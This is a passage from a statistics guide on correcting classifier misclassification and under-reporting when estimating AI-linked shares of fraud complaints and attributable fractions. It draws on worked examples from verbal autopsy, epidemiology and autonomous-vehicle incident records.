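PPI's advantage depends on the sample being random. The original validation sample was not, since 200 of its 600 complaints were AI-linked. The classifier flagged 180 complaints in that sample, an undercount of 20, or 3.3 percentage points. Using PPI with this sample would add those 3.3 points to the 12% and give 15.3%, far above the 9.3% from Rogan-Gladen.

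The Rogan-Gladen estimate avoids this error because sensitivity and specificity do not depend directly on the mix of records. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the same trade-off with a method that converts a language model's scores into calibrated estimates. The calibration method made better use of the human labels when the labelled records matched the rest. But when the share of positives among the labelled records was 30% or 70%, which differed from the share in the test data, its estimates were 14 percentage points too high or too low. The Rogan-Gladen estimates had an average bias of less than one percentage point.

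If the analyst deliberately oversampled some records from her file, such as those the classifier flagged, she knows by how much and can weight the labels accordingly, so PPI++ is still the better choice. If her labels come from police evidence, another agency or an earlier year, she usually has no such weights, and Rogan-Gladen is safer.

Rogan-Gladen still requires the error rates to be the same in both places, and a low J magnifies any difference. Suppose that the true share of complaints involving voice cloning stays at 9.3% for two years, but the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 8% because more victims of human impostors blame AI. The flagged share then rises from 12% to 14.7%. If the analyst corrects both years with the old error rates, she will wrongly report a rise from 9.3% to 13.0%.

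Fiedler studied this problem in comparisons of AI models whose answers a language model marks as right or wrong. In one simulation, J was 0.3 for one model's answers and 0.6 for the other's, and correcting both with the same error rates gave a more biased comparison than not correcting at all. The problem also arose with real biology exam questions, where one language model had a J of 0.09 when marking answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when marking those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Using the same error rates for both gave an estimated difference in the wrong direction, with high confidence.

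Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group, and the difference in J between groups, before trusting a comparison. For incident records, this means labelling some complaints from each year, country or product being compared. An interval for the difference that includes zero does not show that J is the same across groups, because small samples can easily miss a real difference.

### Verbal autopsy: correcting many categories at once

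Public health researchers have used this kind of correction on a large scale for deaths that no doctor certified. In a *verbal autopsy*, an interviewer asks relatives about the dead person's symptoms, and a computer program then assigns a cause of death. The programs are often wrong, as are classifiers that have to judge a fraud from the victim's account.

*Correcting for Verbal Autopsy Misclassification Bias in Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates* (Fiksel, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) starts with a hypothetical program that assigns each death to one of two causes, A or B. The program correctly assigns 95% of deaths from A and 65% of deaths from B, and it assigns 53% of all deaths to A. Since it wrongly assigns the other 35% of deaths from B to A, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the true share of A as (53% − 35%)/(95% − 35%), or 30%.

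With more categories, each cause can be mistaken for any other, so the analyst needs a table of error rates. An invented version for fraud complaints might look like this:

| True category | Labelled voice cloning | Labelled other AI | Labelled no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice cloning (10% of the file) | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Other AI (20%) | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| No AI (70%) | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Share of the file with this label | 12.5% | 16.5% | 71% |

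Each labelled share is the average of the rates in its column, weighted by the true shares. For voice cloning, the labelled share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.7 × 5% = 12.5%. The analyst knows the labelled shares in the bottom row, estimates these rates from a validation sample, and then solves for the true shares. In this file, AI's total labelled share is 29%, close to the true 30%, but the labels overstate voice cloning (12.5% instead of 10%) and understate other AI (16.5% instead of 20%).

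Solving the equations directly often fails when there are many categories. If a classifier labels voice-cloning incidents and other AI incidents in almost the same way, small changes in the labelled shares cause large changes in the solution, and some estimated shares may be negative. Fiksel and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian model that estimates the error rates and the true shares together and keeps every share between 0 and 100%.

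The correction can be very large. *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 1,192 deaths of newborns in Mozambique. The error rates came from 1,379 deaths in seven countries for which experts had determined the cause from tissue samples and laboratory tests. Across those countries, the three verbal autopsy algorithms studied correctly classified only 12% to 22% of deaths from sepsis, meningitis and related infections. Correcting for this raised the estimated share of deaths from these infections in Mozambique from 26% to 58% (95% credible interval 47% to 68%). A classifier that usually misses a category can therefore still support an estimate of that category's share, as long as its mistakes follow a stable pattern. Nobody can check that the pattern held for the Mozambican deaths,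 because their true causes are unknown.

The error rates also varied between countries, for reasons that could easily arise with incident records. One program identified 6% of the infection deaths in South Africa and 31% in Kenya. It checks causes in a ranked order and assigns the first that fits, so it often recorded premature birth or pneumonia for babies who also met its criteria for sepsis. It can't identify suffocation at birth without a record of how soon the baby cried, which was missing for 7 of 20 relevant deaths in Kenya and 11 of 17 in South Africa. A fraud classifier's sensitivity could vary between agencies in the same way if only some complaint forms include a question about how the caller sounded.

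Estimating separate error rates for every country requires more data than researchers usually have. *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues, 2023) used 570 validated deaths from six countries and five causes. That is an average of fewer than four deaths for each combination of country, true cause and assigned cause, and about a third of the combinations had none. The paper's model pulls each country's error rates towards the average for all countries, more strongly where there are fewer deaths. An analyst with small validation samples from several years or agencies could use the same approach. In the 2026 study, the country-specific rates for newborns were 34% to 38% closer to the observed rates than a single set of rates was. Part of this improvement comes from the model's flexibility, because the researchers tested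 it on the same deaths they had fitted it to.

*VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that does these calculations and also accepts error rates for any other classifier that sorts records into categories. By default, the software stabilises the results by pulling the corrected shares towards the raw ones, which needs care when a category is rare. In the fraud file with 400 flags, every flag behind the raw share of 4% could be a false alarm, so pulling the estimate towards 4% would make voice cloning look more common than the evidence supports.

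Some deaths have several causes, just as some frauds depend on both a cloned voice and leaked data. *Multi-Cause Calibration of Verbal Autopsy–Based Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates* extends the method to records with more than one probable cause.

PPI can also show how causes vary between groups of people. *From Narratives to Numbers* (Fan, Visokay and colleagues, 2024) applied it to verbal autopsies to estimate how cause of death varied with age, using several language-processing methods to predict the cause from relatives' own words. The researchers used the true cause for 20% of the deaths from one site in India and predictions for the rest. After correction, the results matched those from the true causes for all four methods shown, whose accuracy ranged from 60% to 75%. Without correction, a method with 63% accuracy came closer to the truth than one with 68%, so accuracy alone was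 a poor guide to which predictions were safe to use. A fraud analyst could use the same technique to estimate whether voice cloning accounts for a larger share of complaints from older victims.

GPT-4, the most accurate of the methods, left 1,503 of 6,763 accounts unclassified. The researchers read these and found no useful information about the cause of death. 178 of them contained only a note that the interviewee had thanked the interviewer. A complaints file will contain similar entries, and a classifier limited to yes or no will usually count them as not AI-linked. If the classifier also has a "cannot tell" option, the analyst can see how much of her estimate rests on records with no evidence either way.

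## Credible intervals for the fraction under misclassification

To estimate the PAF, an analyst needs data on both victims and people who were not harmed, and her classifier will make mistakes about both groups. Those mistakes can lower the PAF, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on their type.

Errors in one variable are *nondifferential* if they are equally likely whatever the true value of the other variable. For example, errors in survey answers about AI use are nondifferential if fraud victims and other customers are equally likely to answer wrongly. If victims remember their AI use better than other customers do, the errors are *differential*.

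### Errors in recording exposure

A hypothetical bank has 10,000 customers, 2,000 of whom use an AI investment tool. Over a year, 4% of the users and 1% of the others lose money to fraud, so the relative risk is 4. There are 160 victims in total, so the overall risk is 1.6% and the population attributable fraction (PAF) is (1.6 − 1)/1.6, or 37.5%.

The bank doesn't know who uses the tool, so a language model guesses from each customer's messages. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 95%, for victims and other customers alike:

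| | Flagged as users | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Actual users | 1,600 (64 victims) | 400 (16 victims) |
| Non-users | 400 (4 victims) | 7,600 (76 victims) |
| Total | 2,000 (68 victims) | 8,000 (92 victims) |

The analyst sees only the bottom row. The risk among unflagged customers is 92/8,000, or 1.15%, so she calculates a PAF of (1.6 − 1.15)/1.6, or 28.1%.

The estimate is too low because the unflagged group includes 400 users, who raise its risk. The bank as a whole is 20% users, so its risk exceeds the non-users' risk by 20% of the gap between users and non-users. The unflagged group is 5% users, so its risk exceeds the non-users' risk by 5% of that gap. The analyst's comparison therefore captures only 15 of the 20 points, or three quarters of the true effect. With Se for sensitivity, e for the exposed share of the population and e* for the flagged share, missed users make up e(1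 − Se)/(1 − e*) of the unflagged group. The same reasoning then gives

apparent PAF = true PAF × (Se − e*) / (1 − e*)

For the bank, this is 37.5% × (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 28.1%.

The relative risk does not appear in the multiplier, so a tool with a relative risk of 2 or 20 would also lose a quarter of its PAF. Hsieh and Walter (1988), in *The effect of non‐differential exposure misclassification on estimates*, describe this constant proportion and find that sensitivity affects the bias more than specificity does. The same bank with other error rates shows how large the difference is:

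| Sensitivity | Specificity | Apparent RR | Apparent PAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 3.0 | 28.1% |
| 80% | 100% | 3.5 | 28.6% |
| 100% | 95% | 3.5 | 37.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 2.0 | 37.5% |

With perfect sensitivity, every unflagged customer is a true non-user, so false alarms don't bias the comparison group's risk. In the last row, false alarms halve the relative risk but raise the apparent share of users from 20% to 60%, and the two changes cancel exactly in Levin's formula.

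Hsieh and Walter also find that the bias grows as the exposure becomes more common. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the apparent PAF falls from 79% of the true PAF when 2% of customers use the tool to 60% when 60% of customers do.

By contrast, when an analyst corrects the AI-linked share of a file, specificity matters most if AI-linked records are rare. The PAF estimate differs because she applies the same classifier to victims and other customers, so false alarms inflate apparent AI use in both groups. She loses this protection if she classifies only the victims and takes the relative risk from elsewhere. In the last row of the table, the model would flag 120 of the 160 victims, or 75%. Using that share with the correct relative risk of 4 in Miettinen's formula gives a PAF of 56%, far above the true 37.5%.

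### Counting doubtful cases as exposed

Only missed exposure biases the PAF, so analysts can reduce the bias by defining exposure broadly. *Attributable risk* (Wacholder, Benichou and colleagues, 1994) recommends putting only unexposed people in one group and everyone who was or might have been exposed in the other. An analyst who sorts customers into "used the tool", "did not use it" and "cannot tell" would put the "cannot tell" group with the users.

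This works only if the errors are nondifferential. If investigators look more closely at victims' records, for example, a smaller share of victims than of other customers will end up in the "cannot tell" group, and the PAF will be biased. The broad group also shouldn't include other harmful exposures. If it includes customers who used a rival tool that also leads people into frauds, the PAF will include harm from both tools.

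False alarms also widen the interval, because they shrink the comparison group. In a random sample of 10,000 customers like the invented bank's, the 95% interval would be about ± 9.6 percentage points with perfect classification. With perfect sensitivity and 95% specificity, it would be ± 10.1 points. With 50% specificity, it would be ± 16.7 points, because the baseline risk would be estimated from 40 victims instead of 80. Walter, Hsieh and Liu (2007) conclude in *Effect of exposure misclassification on the mean squared error* that analysts can safely ignore this loss of precision only when the exposure measure is very accurate. In a few cases they found a smaller average squared error with misclassified exposure than with accurate exposure, but only where sensitivity was poor and the bias relatively large.

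A broad definition of exposure also makes results harder to apply elsewhere. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes an example in which the epidemiologist Sander Greenland applied Swedish results to the United States and got an attributable fraction of 25% with two exposure categories and 15% with three. The effect of a broad category depends on the mix of people in it, and that mix differed between the countries. Similarly, the effect of "any use of an AI tool" at a bank with many heavy users would be misleading if applied to a bank where most people had tried the tool once.

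### Errors in detecting the harm

The bank may also be wrong about who lost money. Suppose it knows exactly who uses the tool, but identifies victims with a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The recorded harm rate is then 1% in a group with no victims, and rises by 0.89 percentage points for each percentage point of true risk. The recorded rates are 4.56% for users, 1.89% for non-users and 2.42% overall, which gives a PAF of 22%.

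With f for the false-positive rate and d* for the overall recorded harm rate, the general result is

apparent PAF = true PAF × (1 − f/d*)

The classifier's sensitivity affects the result only through d*. If there are no false positives, f is zero and the PAF is correct, even if the classifier misses half the victims. This requires the classifier to miss the same proportion of victims among users as among non-users, so that both risks fall by the same factor.

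False positives bias the apparent PAF more when the harm is rare. If fraud were ten times rarer at this bank, with the same classifier and the same true PAF of 37.5%, the apparent PAF would be only 4.7%. Hsieh (1991), in *The effect of non‐differential outcome misclassification on estimates*, finds that this pattern holds in general and that specificity matters more than sensitivity.

Hsieh warns, however, that perfect specificity is not enough when the PAF is based on an odds ratio. If the abattoir survey had missed half of the ill workers in both groups, the relative risk would still be 1.90, but the odds ratio would fall from 2.69 to 2.18 because the missed cases would count as healthy workers. This makes little difference for rare harms.

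To correct the bias, the analyst divides the apparent PAF by 1 − f/d*, so she needs a precise estimate of f. At the invented bank, the apparent PAF is 22%, and the corrected PAF is 28% if f is 0.5%, 37.5% if f is 1%, and 58% if f is 1.5%. To estimate f to within half a percentage point, she would need a validation sample with well over a thousand customers who lost nothing.

According to *Implications of Nondifferential Misclassification on Estimates of Attributable Risk* (2018), nondifferential errors in exposure or harm always bias the PAF towards zero, unless sensitivity for exposure or specificity for harm is perfect. If both kinds of error occur independently, their multipliers are multiplied together. For the bank, this gives 0.75 × 0.587, or 0.44, so its PAF would appear to be 16.5%. These results hold on average, but chance can still push the estimate from a single sample above the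 true value. An analyst therefore can't present the estimate as a minimum just because the errors are nondifferential.

Errors in the two variables are often dependent, especially when they come from the same source. Suppose the tool is harmless, and 20 of its 2,000 users and 80 of the 8,000 other customers lose money. If 50 customers who neither used the tool nor lost anything falsely report both, the apparent PAF is 33%, although only one customer in 200 made a false report. A language model that classifies both fraud and AI use from the same message could produce similar errors. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* (Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold, 2021) offers a correction for joint errors, but it relies on validation data.

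Adjusting for other risk factors makes even the direction of the bias hard to predict. Adjusting for a confounder recorded with errors removes only part of the confounding. In *The effect of risk factor misclassification on the partial population attributable risk*, Wong, Peskoe and Spiegelman (2018) studied the fraction attributable to one risk factor when others stay as they are. They found that nondifferential errors can occasionally make this fraction too high. In their data on colorectal cancer, misclassification inflated the fraction for low folate intake by 48%. The estimate for red meat was 14% or 60%, depending on whether they allowed for misclassification.

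### Errors that differ between victims and others

Customers who have lost money have a reason to search their messages for signs of AI, and some will blame it wrongly. Others may be too embarrassed to admit that they followed a chatbot's advice. The next table returns to the invented bank with a true PAF of 37.5%. The classifier's sensitivity and specificity are always 80% and 95% for customers who lost nothing, but they vary for victims:

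| Victims' records | Sensitivity for victims | Specificity for victims | Apparent PAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors as for other customers | 80% | 95% | 28.1% |
| Victims look for AI, and some blame it wrongly | 95% | 85% | 43.6% |
| Victims conceal their AI use | 50% | 95% | 9.6% |

With the error rates in the middle row, even a harmless tool would appear to have a PAF of about 14%.

Correcting for the wrong kind of error can leave an estimate further from the truth than not correcting it at all. *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions*, by Johnson, Flanders and colleagues, shows this with data on 8,123 American women who reported their height and weight before researchers measured them. The odds ratio linking obesity to diabetes was 6.06 with measured obesity and 5.53, or 9% too low, with self-reported obesity.

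Johnson and colleagues then corrected the self-reports using published error rates, as an analyst without the measurements would have to do. They tried four assumptions about whether the errors differed between women with and without diabetes. The corrected odds ratios ranged from 6.39 to 9.37, and three of the four were further from the truth than the uncorrected one. The self-reports identified obesity better among women with diabetes, by nine percentage points, and the best of the four assumptions allowed for a difference in that direction.

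Simulations by Johnson and colleagues show how much the assumed error rates matter. In one, 10% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it are exposed, and sensitivity and specificity are 90% for everyone, so about 18% of each group appear exposed. If an analyst wrongly assumes that both rates are 95% for people with the disease, she corrects their 18% to 14.4% instead of the true 10%. If she assumes 85%, she corrects it to 4.3%. Either way, she finds an association that doesn't exist. When they drew the error rates from distributions instead of fixing them, the resulting intervals still often missed the true value.

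An analyst therefore needs separate validation samples for people with and without the harm. Such samples are hard to find. Burstyn and Luta (2025) write in *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios* that validation studies checking workers' reports of night shifts against employment records are rare and badly needed. If the provider of an AI tool shared records of who used it, analysts could check reported use against them in the same way.

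### Building the interval when the error rates are uncertain

The calculation for the abattoir workers treated the blood test for exposure as accurate. Pirikahu and colleagues also analysed the survey allowing for errors in the test, assuming the error rates were the same for ill and well workers. This model has five unknowns: the risk among exposed workers, the risk among unexposed workers, the exposed share, and the test's sensitivity and specificity. The table has only three independent counts, so the model is under-identified.

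The missing information has to come from priors. Pirikahu and colleagues gave the four true cells a flat Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1) prior and based their priors for the test's sensitivity and specificity on expert opinion. The sensitivity prior was Beta(25, 3), with a mean of 89% and a 95% interval from about 76% to 98%. The specificity prior was Beta(30, 1.5), with a mean of 95% and a 95% interval from about 86% to nearly 100%.

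Their best method was *importance sampling*, in which the analyst draws from a convenient distribution and then weights the draws to make up for not using the right one. It works as follows:

1. Draw the shares of the four observed cells, as if the test were accurate. For the abattoir data, they come from Dirichlet(23, 26, 83, 252).
2. Draw a sensitivity and a specificity from their priors.
3. Calculate the true cells that would produce the observed ones with these error rates.
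4. Reject the draw if any true cell is negative.
5. Give each remaining draw a weight of 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)².
6. Compute the PAF from the true cells, and take the weighted 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

Step 3 applies the Rogan-Gladen correction separately to ill and well workers. Suppose step 1 produces exactly the observed shares, and step 2 produces a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of the 104 ill workers, 22 tested positive. If none had been exposed, 5% of them, or 5.2, would be expected to test positive falsely. The correction subtracts this number and divides by 0.85, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so the corrected number of exposed ill workers is (22 − 5.2)/0.85 = 19.8. Of the 276 well workers, 25 tested positive, which gives (25 − 13.8)/0.85 = 13.2 exposed.

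That leaves 84.2 ill among 347.1 unexposed workers, a risk of 24.3%. The overall risk is still 27.4%, so the correction raises the PAF from 10.0% to 11.3%. The weight is 1/0.85², or 1.38.

Other error rates applied to the same observed shares give different results:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Exposed and ill | Exposed and well | PAF | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 19.8 | 13.2 | 11.3% | 1.38 |
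| 80% | 97% | 24.5 | 21.7 | 13.0% | 1.69 |
| 90% | 90% | 14.5 | −3.3 | Rejected | 0 |

The third draw is impossible because a false-positive rate of 10% would produce more positive tests among the well workers than the survey's 9.1%. Pirikahu and colleagues rejected about 13% of their draws for this reason, so the data rule out some of the lower specificities.

The weights are necessary because the flat prior applies to the true cells, but step 1 draws the observed ones. An inaccurate test makes exposed and unexposed people look more alike, so the observed tables span a narrower range than the true ones. If sensitivity + specificity − 1 is 0.5, the observed share exposed can vary only half as much as the true share, among both the ill and the well. The same prior probability then covers a quarter of the space, so each observed table in it needs four times the weight.

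With these steps, Pirikahu and colleagues estimated a PAF of 0.12, with a 95% credible interval of 0.04 to 0.21. Without correcting for the test's errors, the interval was about 0.035 to 0.18. The correction therefore had a modest effect, raising both ends by roughly 15%.

If the analyst believes that the errors are nondifferential, she should use the same pair of error rates for ill and well workers in each draw. The multiplier (Se − e*)/(1 − e*) contains only the sensitivity and the observed flagged share, so the PAF then doesn't depend on specificity. With a sensitivity of 90%, the PAF is 11.3% for any specificity the data allow. But if specificity is 93% for ill workers and 97% for well ones, the PAF is 8.1%, and if the two are reversed, it is 14.4%. Drawing separate rates for the two groups therefore widens the interval, which is appropriate if she suspects small differences but should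 be a deliberate choice.

The same sampler can allow for errors in detecting the harm. The analyst draws two more error rates, solves for the true cells by correcting for both kinds of error, and multiplies the weight by the corresponding factor for the harm classifier. This works if the two kinds of error are independent. It raises the number of unknowns to seven, while the number of free counts stays at three.

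### Why more data does not settle the answer

Suppose that the survey had covered 38,000 workers and found the same proportions. Without test errors, a sample 100 times larger would shrink the interval to about a tenth of its width, or less than two percentage points. Allowing for the errors, an analyst would know the observed table almost exactly, but still not the sensitivity:

| Assumed sensitivity | PAF for the same observed table |
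|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 11.3% |
| 80% | 13.0% |
| 75% | 14.0% |

Every row fits the data equally well. With unlimited data in these proportions and the experts' priors, the 95% credible interval would settle at about 10% to 14%. The resulting distribution, called the *limiting posterior*, is the prior restricted to the combinations of values that fit the data best. Narrowing the interval further would require better information about the test.

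The shape of this posterior also causes trouble for standard software. The well-fitting combinations form a ridge that becomes narrower as the sample grows. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves from one combination to the next in small steps, and on a narrow ridge most directions lead off it. Successive draws are then nearly the same, so 1,000 of them may contain no more information than a handful of independent ones. Pirikahu and colleagues measured this *effective sample size* for the PAF, using 100,000 iterations of each method:

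| Method | Effective draws per 1,000, with 380 workers | With 38,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 849 | 851 |
| Gibbs sampler | 354 | 3.6 |
| Random walk | 177 | 5.2 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 163 | Could not be tuned |
| Random walk adapted to the ridge | 30 | 18 |

The method in the last row was designed for this problem, and it was the best of the Markov chain methods on the largest sample. Importance sampling was far better and needs no tuning, but the analyst has to rewrite the model so that the data depend only on quantities the data can identify, such as the four observed cells. This is easy for a two-by-two table but can be very difficult for a model with many confounders.

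*Stress-Testing Assumptions* (Oganisian, 2026) is a guide to fitting such models, with code for Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian models. The method treats each person's true exposure as an unknown, along with the risks and the error rates. Oganisian says these analyses are not widely used because there is little accessible guidance and they are hard to program. Stan uses a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so it may work better than the version that Pirikahu and colleagues tuned by hand. The analyst should still check the effective sample size, especially with a lot of data.

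### Priors, validation data and bounds

A prior on sensitivity is easier to judge when converted to an equivalent number of labelled people. Beta(25, 3) is what you get by starting from a flat prior and testing 26 workers known to be exposed, of whom 24 test positive. This prior is reasonable if the experts' opinion comes from a study of similar size, but if they are guessing, it is narrower than their knowledge justifies.

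A real validation sample can replace the prior. If the test had detected 180 of 200 workers known to be exposed, the range for sensitivity would be 85% to 93%, and the interval for the PAF with unlimited survey data would be about 11% to 12%. With only 380 workers in the survey, the interval would still run from about 4% to 20%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of exposed cases. An analyst with few cases should therefore look for more cases before labeling more people, and one with a very large file should label more people first.

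*Misclassification in the Partial Population Attributable Risk* (Wong, 2018) develops Bayesian and conventional corrections of this kind for harms with several risk factors and tests them in simulations. As the analyst adds both validation and survey data, the interval can shrink to a single value, but that value will be wrong if the people in the validation sample are easier to classify than those in the survey.

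Analysts often have to use error rates from other populations. In *Impact of Alcohol Consumption on Multiple Sclerosis*, Malekifar, Nedjat and colleagues (2023) compared 547 patients in Tehran with 1,057 healthy people. Drinking carries a stigma in Iran, so some people may have denied it. The researchers took the sensitivity (79%) and specificity (84%) of self-reports from six studies, none of them conducted in Iran or on patients with multiple sclerosis.

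Before the correction, the PAF for alcohol was 12%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 18%. Malekifar and colleagues then corrected it with three differently shaped distributions for the error rates:

| Shape of the distributions | PAF | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 17% | 0.1% to 47% |
| Beta | 16% | 1.4% to 47% |
| Logit-logistic | 15% | 1.0% to 50% |

The shape of the distribution made little difference, but all three distributions had the same centre and nearly the same range, so this comparison doesn't test whether those values are right for Tehran. It would be more informative to repeat the calculation with a much lower sensitivity, such as 50%, and with different error rates for patients and healthy people. Malekifar and colleagues used only nondifferential errors because they had no data on patients, and they acknowledge that differential errors might have given a different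 result.

An analyst can also avoid a prior and report only the range of PAFs that fit the data. For the abattoir workers, that range is 10% to 100% if the test is better than chance and its errors are nondifferential. The PAF is 10% if the test's sensitivity is 100%. At a sensitivity of 21%, the lowest the data allow, every ill worker would have been exposed and the PAF would be 100%. Assuming a sensitivity of at least 75% narrows the range to between 10% and 14%. These bounds ignore sampling error, which would extend them to roughly 3.5% to 25%.

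Bounds make the assumption easy to see and dispute, but they treat sensitivities of 75% and 90% the same, even if experts consider 90% much more likely. The Bayesian analysis assigns probabilities to these values, and Gustafson asks in *Bayesian inference in partially identified models* how much those probabilities help someone making a decision. They come from the prior, so a reader who doesn't share it has no reason to accept them. Reporting the bounds next to the credible interval shows such a reader how much the prior contributes.

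### How often such intervals are right

A 95% credible interval from an under-identified model is not guaranteed to contain the true value in 95% of repetitions of the same study. With unlimited data, the interval for the abattoir workers contains the true PAF if the test's true sensitivity is between about 74% and 97%, and misses it otherwise. If the survey were repeated with the same test, the interval would therefore contain the true PAF every time or never. Gustafson's *On the behaviour of Bayesian credible intervals in partially identified models* examines which true values cause such intervals to fail.

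95% credible intervals can still contain the true value 95% of the time on average over many different studies. Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, use the term *labwise coverage* for the proportion of intervals that contain the true value when a research team applies the same method to a long series of different questions. This proportion is 95% if the true values vary across those questions exactly as the prior assumes.

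No one knows that distribution exactly, so Gustafson and Greenland simulated the effects of getting it wrong. They generated 500,000 true effects, most of them close to zero, with a data set for each. In this test the data alone could identify the effect, so the prior mattered less than it does for an under-identified model:

| Interval | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 95.0% | 0.62 |
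| Bayesian, correct prior | 95.0% | 0.33 |
| Bayesian, two priors that were too wide | 95.8% and 97.3% | 0.41 and 0.46 |
| Bayesian, two priors that were too narrow | 89.8% and 91.7% | 0.24 and 0.26 |

Priors that were too wide did little harm, and their intervals were still narrower than the conventional ones. Overconfident priors reduced coverage below 95%.

Overconfidence can reduce coverage much more when the model is under-identified. Suppose that true sensitivities vary across many very large surveys as the experts' Beta(25, 3) prior describes. An analyst who puts 95% of her prior probability on a sensitivity between 88% and 92% would then produce intervals that contain the true PAF only about 28% of the time. An analyst who ignores the errors in effect puts all her prior probability on a perfect test, and with so much data her intervals would almost never contain the true PAF. Gustafson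 and Greenland point out that conventional intervals in under-identified problems are extreme Bayesian intervals, and that their coverage falls quickly as the truth moves away from the single value they assume.

They recommend checking coverage by simulation in each application, and demonstrate this with a study of silica dust and lung cancer that lacked data on smoking. For a PAF, the analyst would draw true risks, an exposed share and error rates from a plausible distribution, simulate a survey the size of hers, and check whether the resulting credible interval contains the true PAF. The share of intervals that do, over a few thousand repetitions, estimates the labwise coverage for that distribution. She should then repeat this with distributions that differ from her prior, including one with lower sensitivity and one where victims and other people have different error rates. For example,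 if coverage stays close to 95% when sensitivity is five points lower than she expected but falls to 60% when the errors are differential, she should report both figures with the interval.

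## Incidents that are never recorded

Correcting a classifier's mistakes gives the AI-linked share of recorded incidents, but many incidents are never recorded. The corrected share matches the share among all incidents, on average, only if AI-linked and other incidents are equally likely to be recorded. If so, losing 90% of each kind widens the interval around the estimate without moving its centre.

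### The reporting ratio

Suppose a harm occurs 1,000 times in a year, and AI is involved in 100 of those incidents, or 10%. If a register records 30% of the AI-linked incidents and 10% of the others, it will contain 30 AI-linked incidents and 90 others, so its AI-linked share will be 30/120, or 25%.

The *reporting ratio* is the probability that the register records an AI-linked incident divided by the probability that it records another incident. Here it is 30%/10%, or 3. The correction is easiest with odds, which are the number of AI-linked incidents for each incident without AI. If A incidents are AI-linked and B are not, the true odds are A/B. A register that records a proportion p₁ of the first group and p₀ of the second contains p₁A and p₀B records, so its odds are (p₁/p₀) × (A/B). Therefore

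true odds of AI involvement = recorded odds / reporting ratio

In the example, the recorded odds are 30/90, or 1/3. Dividing by 3 gives 1/9, which is one AI-linked incident for every nine others, so AI-linked incidents make up 10% of the total.

Only the ratio matters. A register that catches 3% of AI-linked incidents and 1% of the others needs the same correction as one that catches 90% and 30%. But the register contains no information about the ratio, and the same recorded share of 25% is compatible with very different true shares:

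| Reporting ratio | True AI-linked share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 6% |

If an analyst knows only that the ratio is between 1 and 5, she can narrow the true share to between 6% and 25%, but no further, however many records she has. A change in the ratio can also look like a change in the true share. If the true share stays at 10% while the ratio rises from 1.5 to 3, the recorded share rises from 14% to 25%.

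The formula requires a register that accepts both kinds of incident, so it can't be used on the AI Incident Database.

A biased share also biases the PAF, even when the relative risk is right. Masters and Reither (2019), in *Accounting for biases in survey-based estimates of population attributable fractions*, illustrate this with hypothetical data on smoking. Their survey recruits unusually healthy smokers, so it contains 450 deaths among smokers instead of the 575 expected from the population's death rates, while the 650 deaths among non-smokers are as expected. This is equivalent to a reporting ratio of 0.78 (450/575). With the correct relative risk, Miettinen's form gives a PAF of 26.3%, but the true PAF is 30.1%. Levin's form is less affected because it uses the exposed share of the whole sample instead of the exposed share of deaths. Masters and Reither recommend it for this situation,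 applied separately at each level of the confounder.

If the analyst also estimates the relative risk from the register, her estimate will be the true value multiplied by the reporting ratio. Suppose that 10% of people use a harmless tool, so users account for 10% of incidents. With a reporting ratio of 3, the tool would appear to triple the risk and to have a PAF of 17%. Unrecorded incidents, like victims whom a classifier misses, leave the PAF unbiased only if the errors are nondifferential.

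### A test against mandatory collision reports

The best available test of news-based AI incident records comes from self-driving cars. California requires every company testing them on public roads to report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database. They report covering 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

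The database had at most four incidents a month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship. News coverage takes time, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation, with the database two months behind the DMV, was only 0.199, which is not statistically significant.

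They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of incidents. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.062. Kappa could not have exceeded about 0.4, because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months, and those months were assigned to a phase that never occurred in the DMV data.

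Small numbers also weaken the correlation. If collisions averaged nine a month with a standard deviation of five, and a register recorded a random one in fifteen, its monthly counts would correlate with the true counts at only about 0.4. The two sources also cover different places and events. The DMV reports include minor collisions but only in California, whereas the database draws on news from several jurisdictions and includes some incidents that were not collisions.

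One episode shows more directly how press coverage can distort the record. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the DMV data fell from six to eight a month to almost none. But autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly between the six months before the suspension and the six months after. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to a spike in media coverage, although it was small enough to be due to chance.

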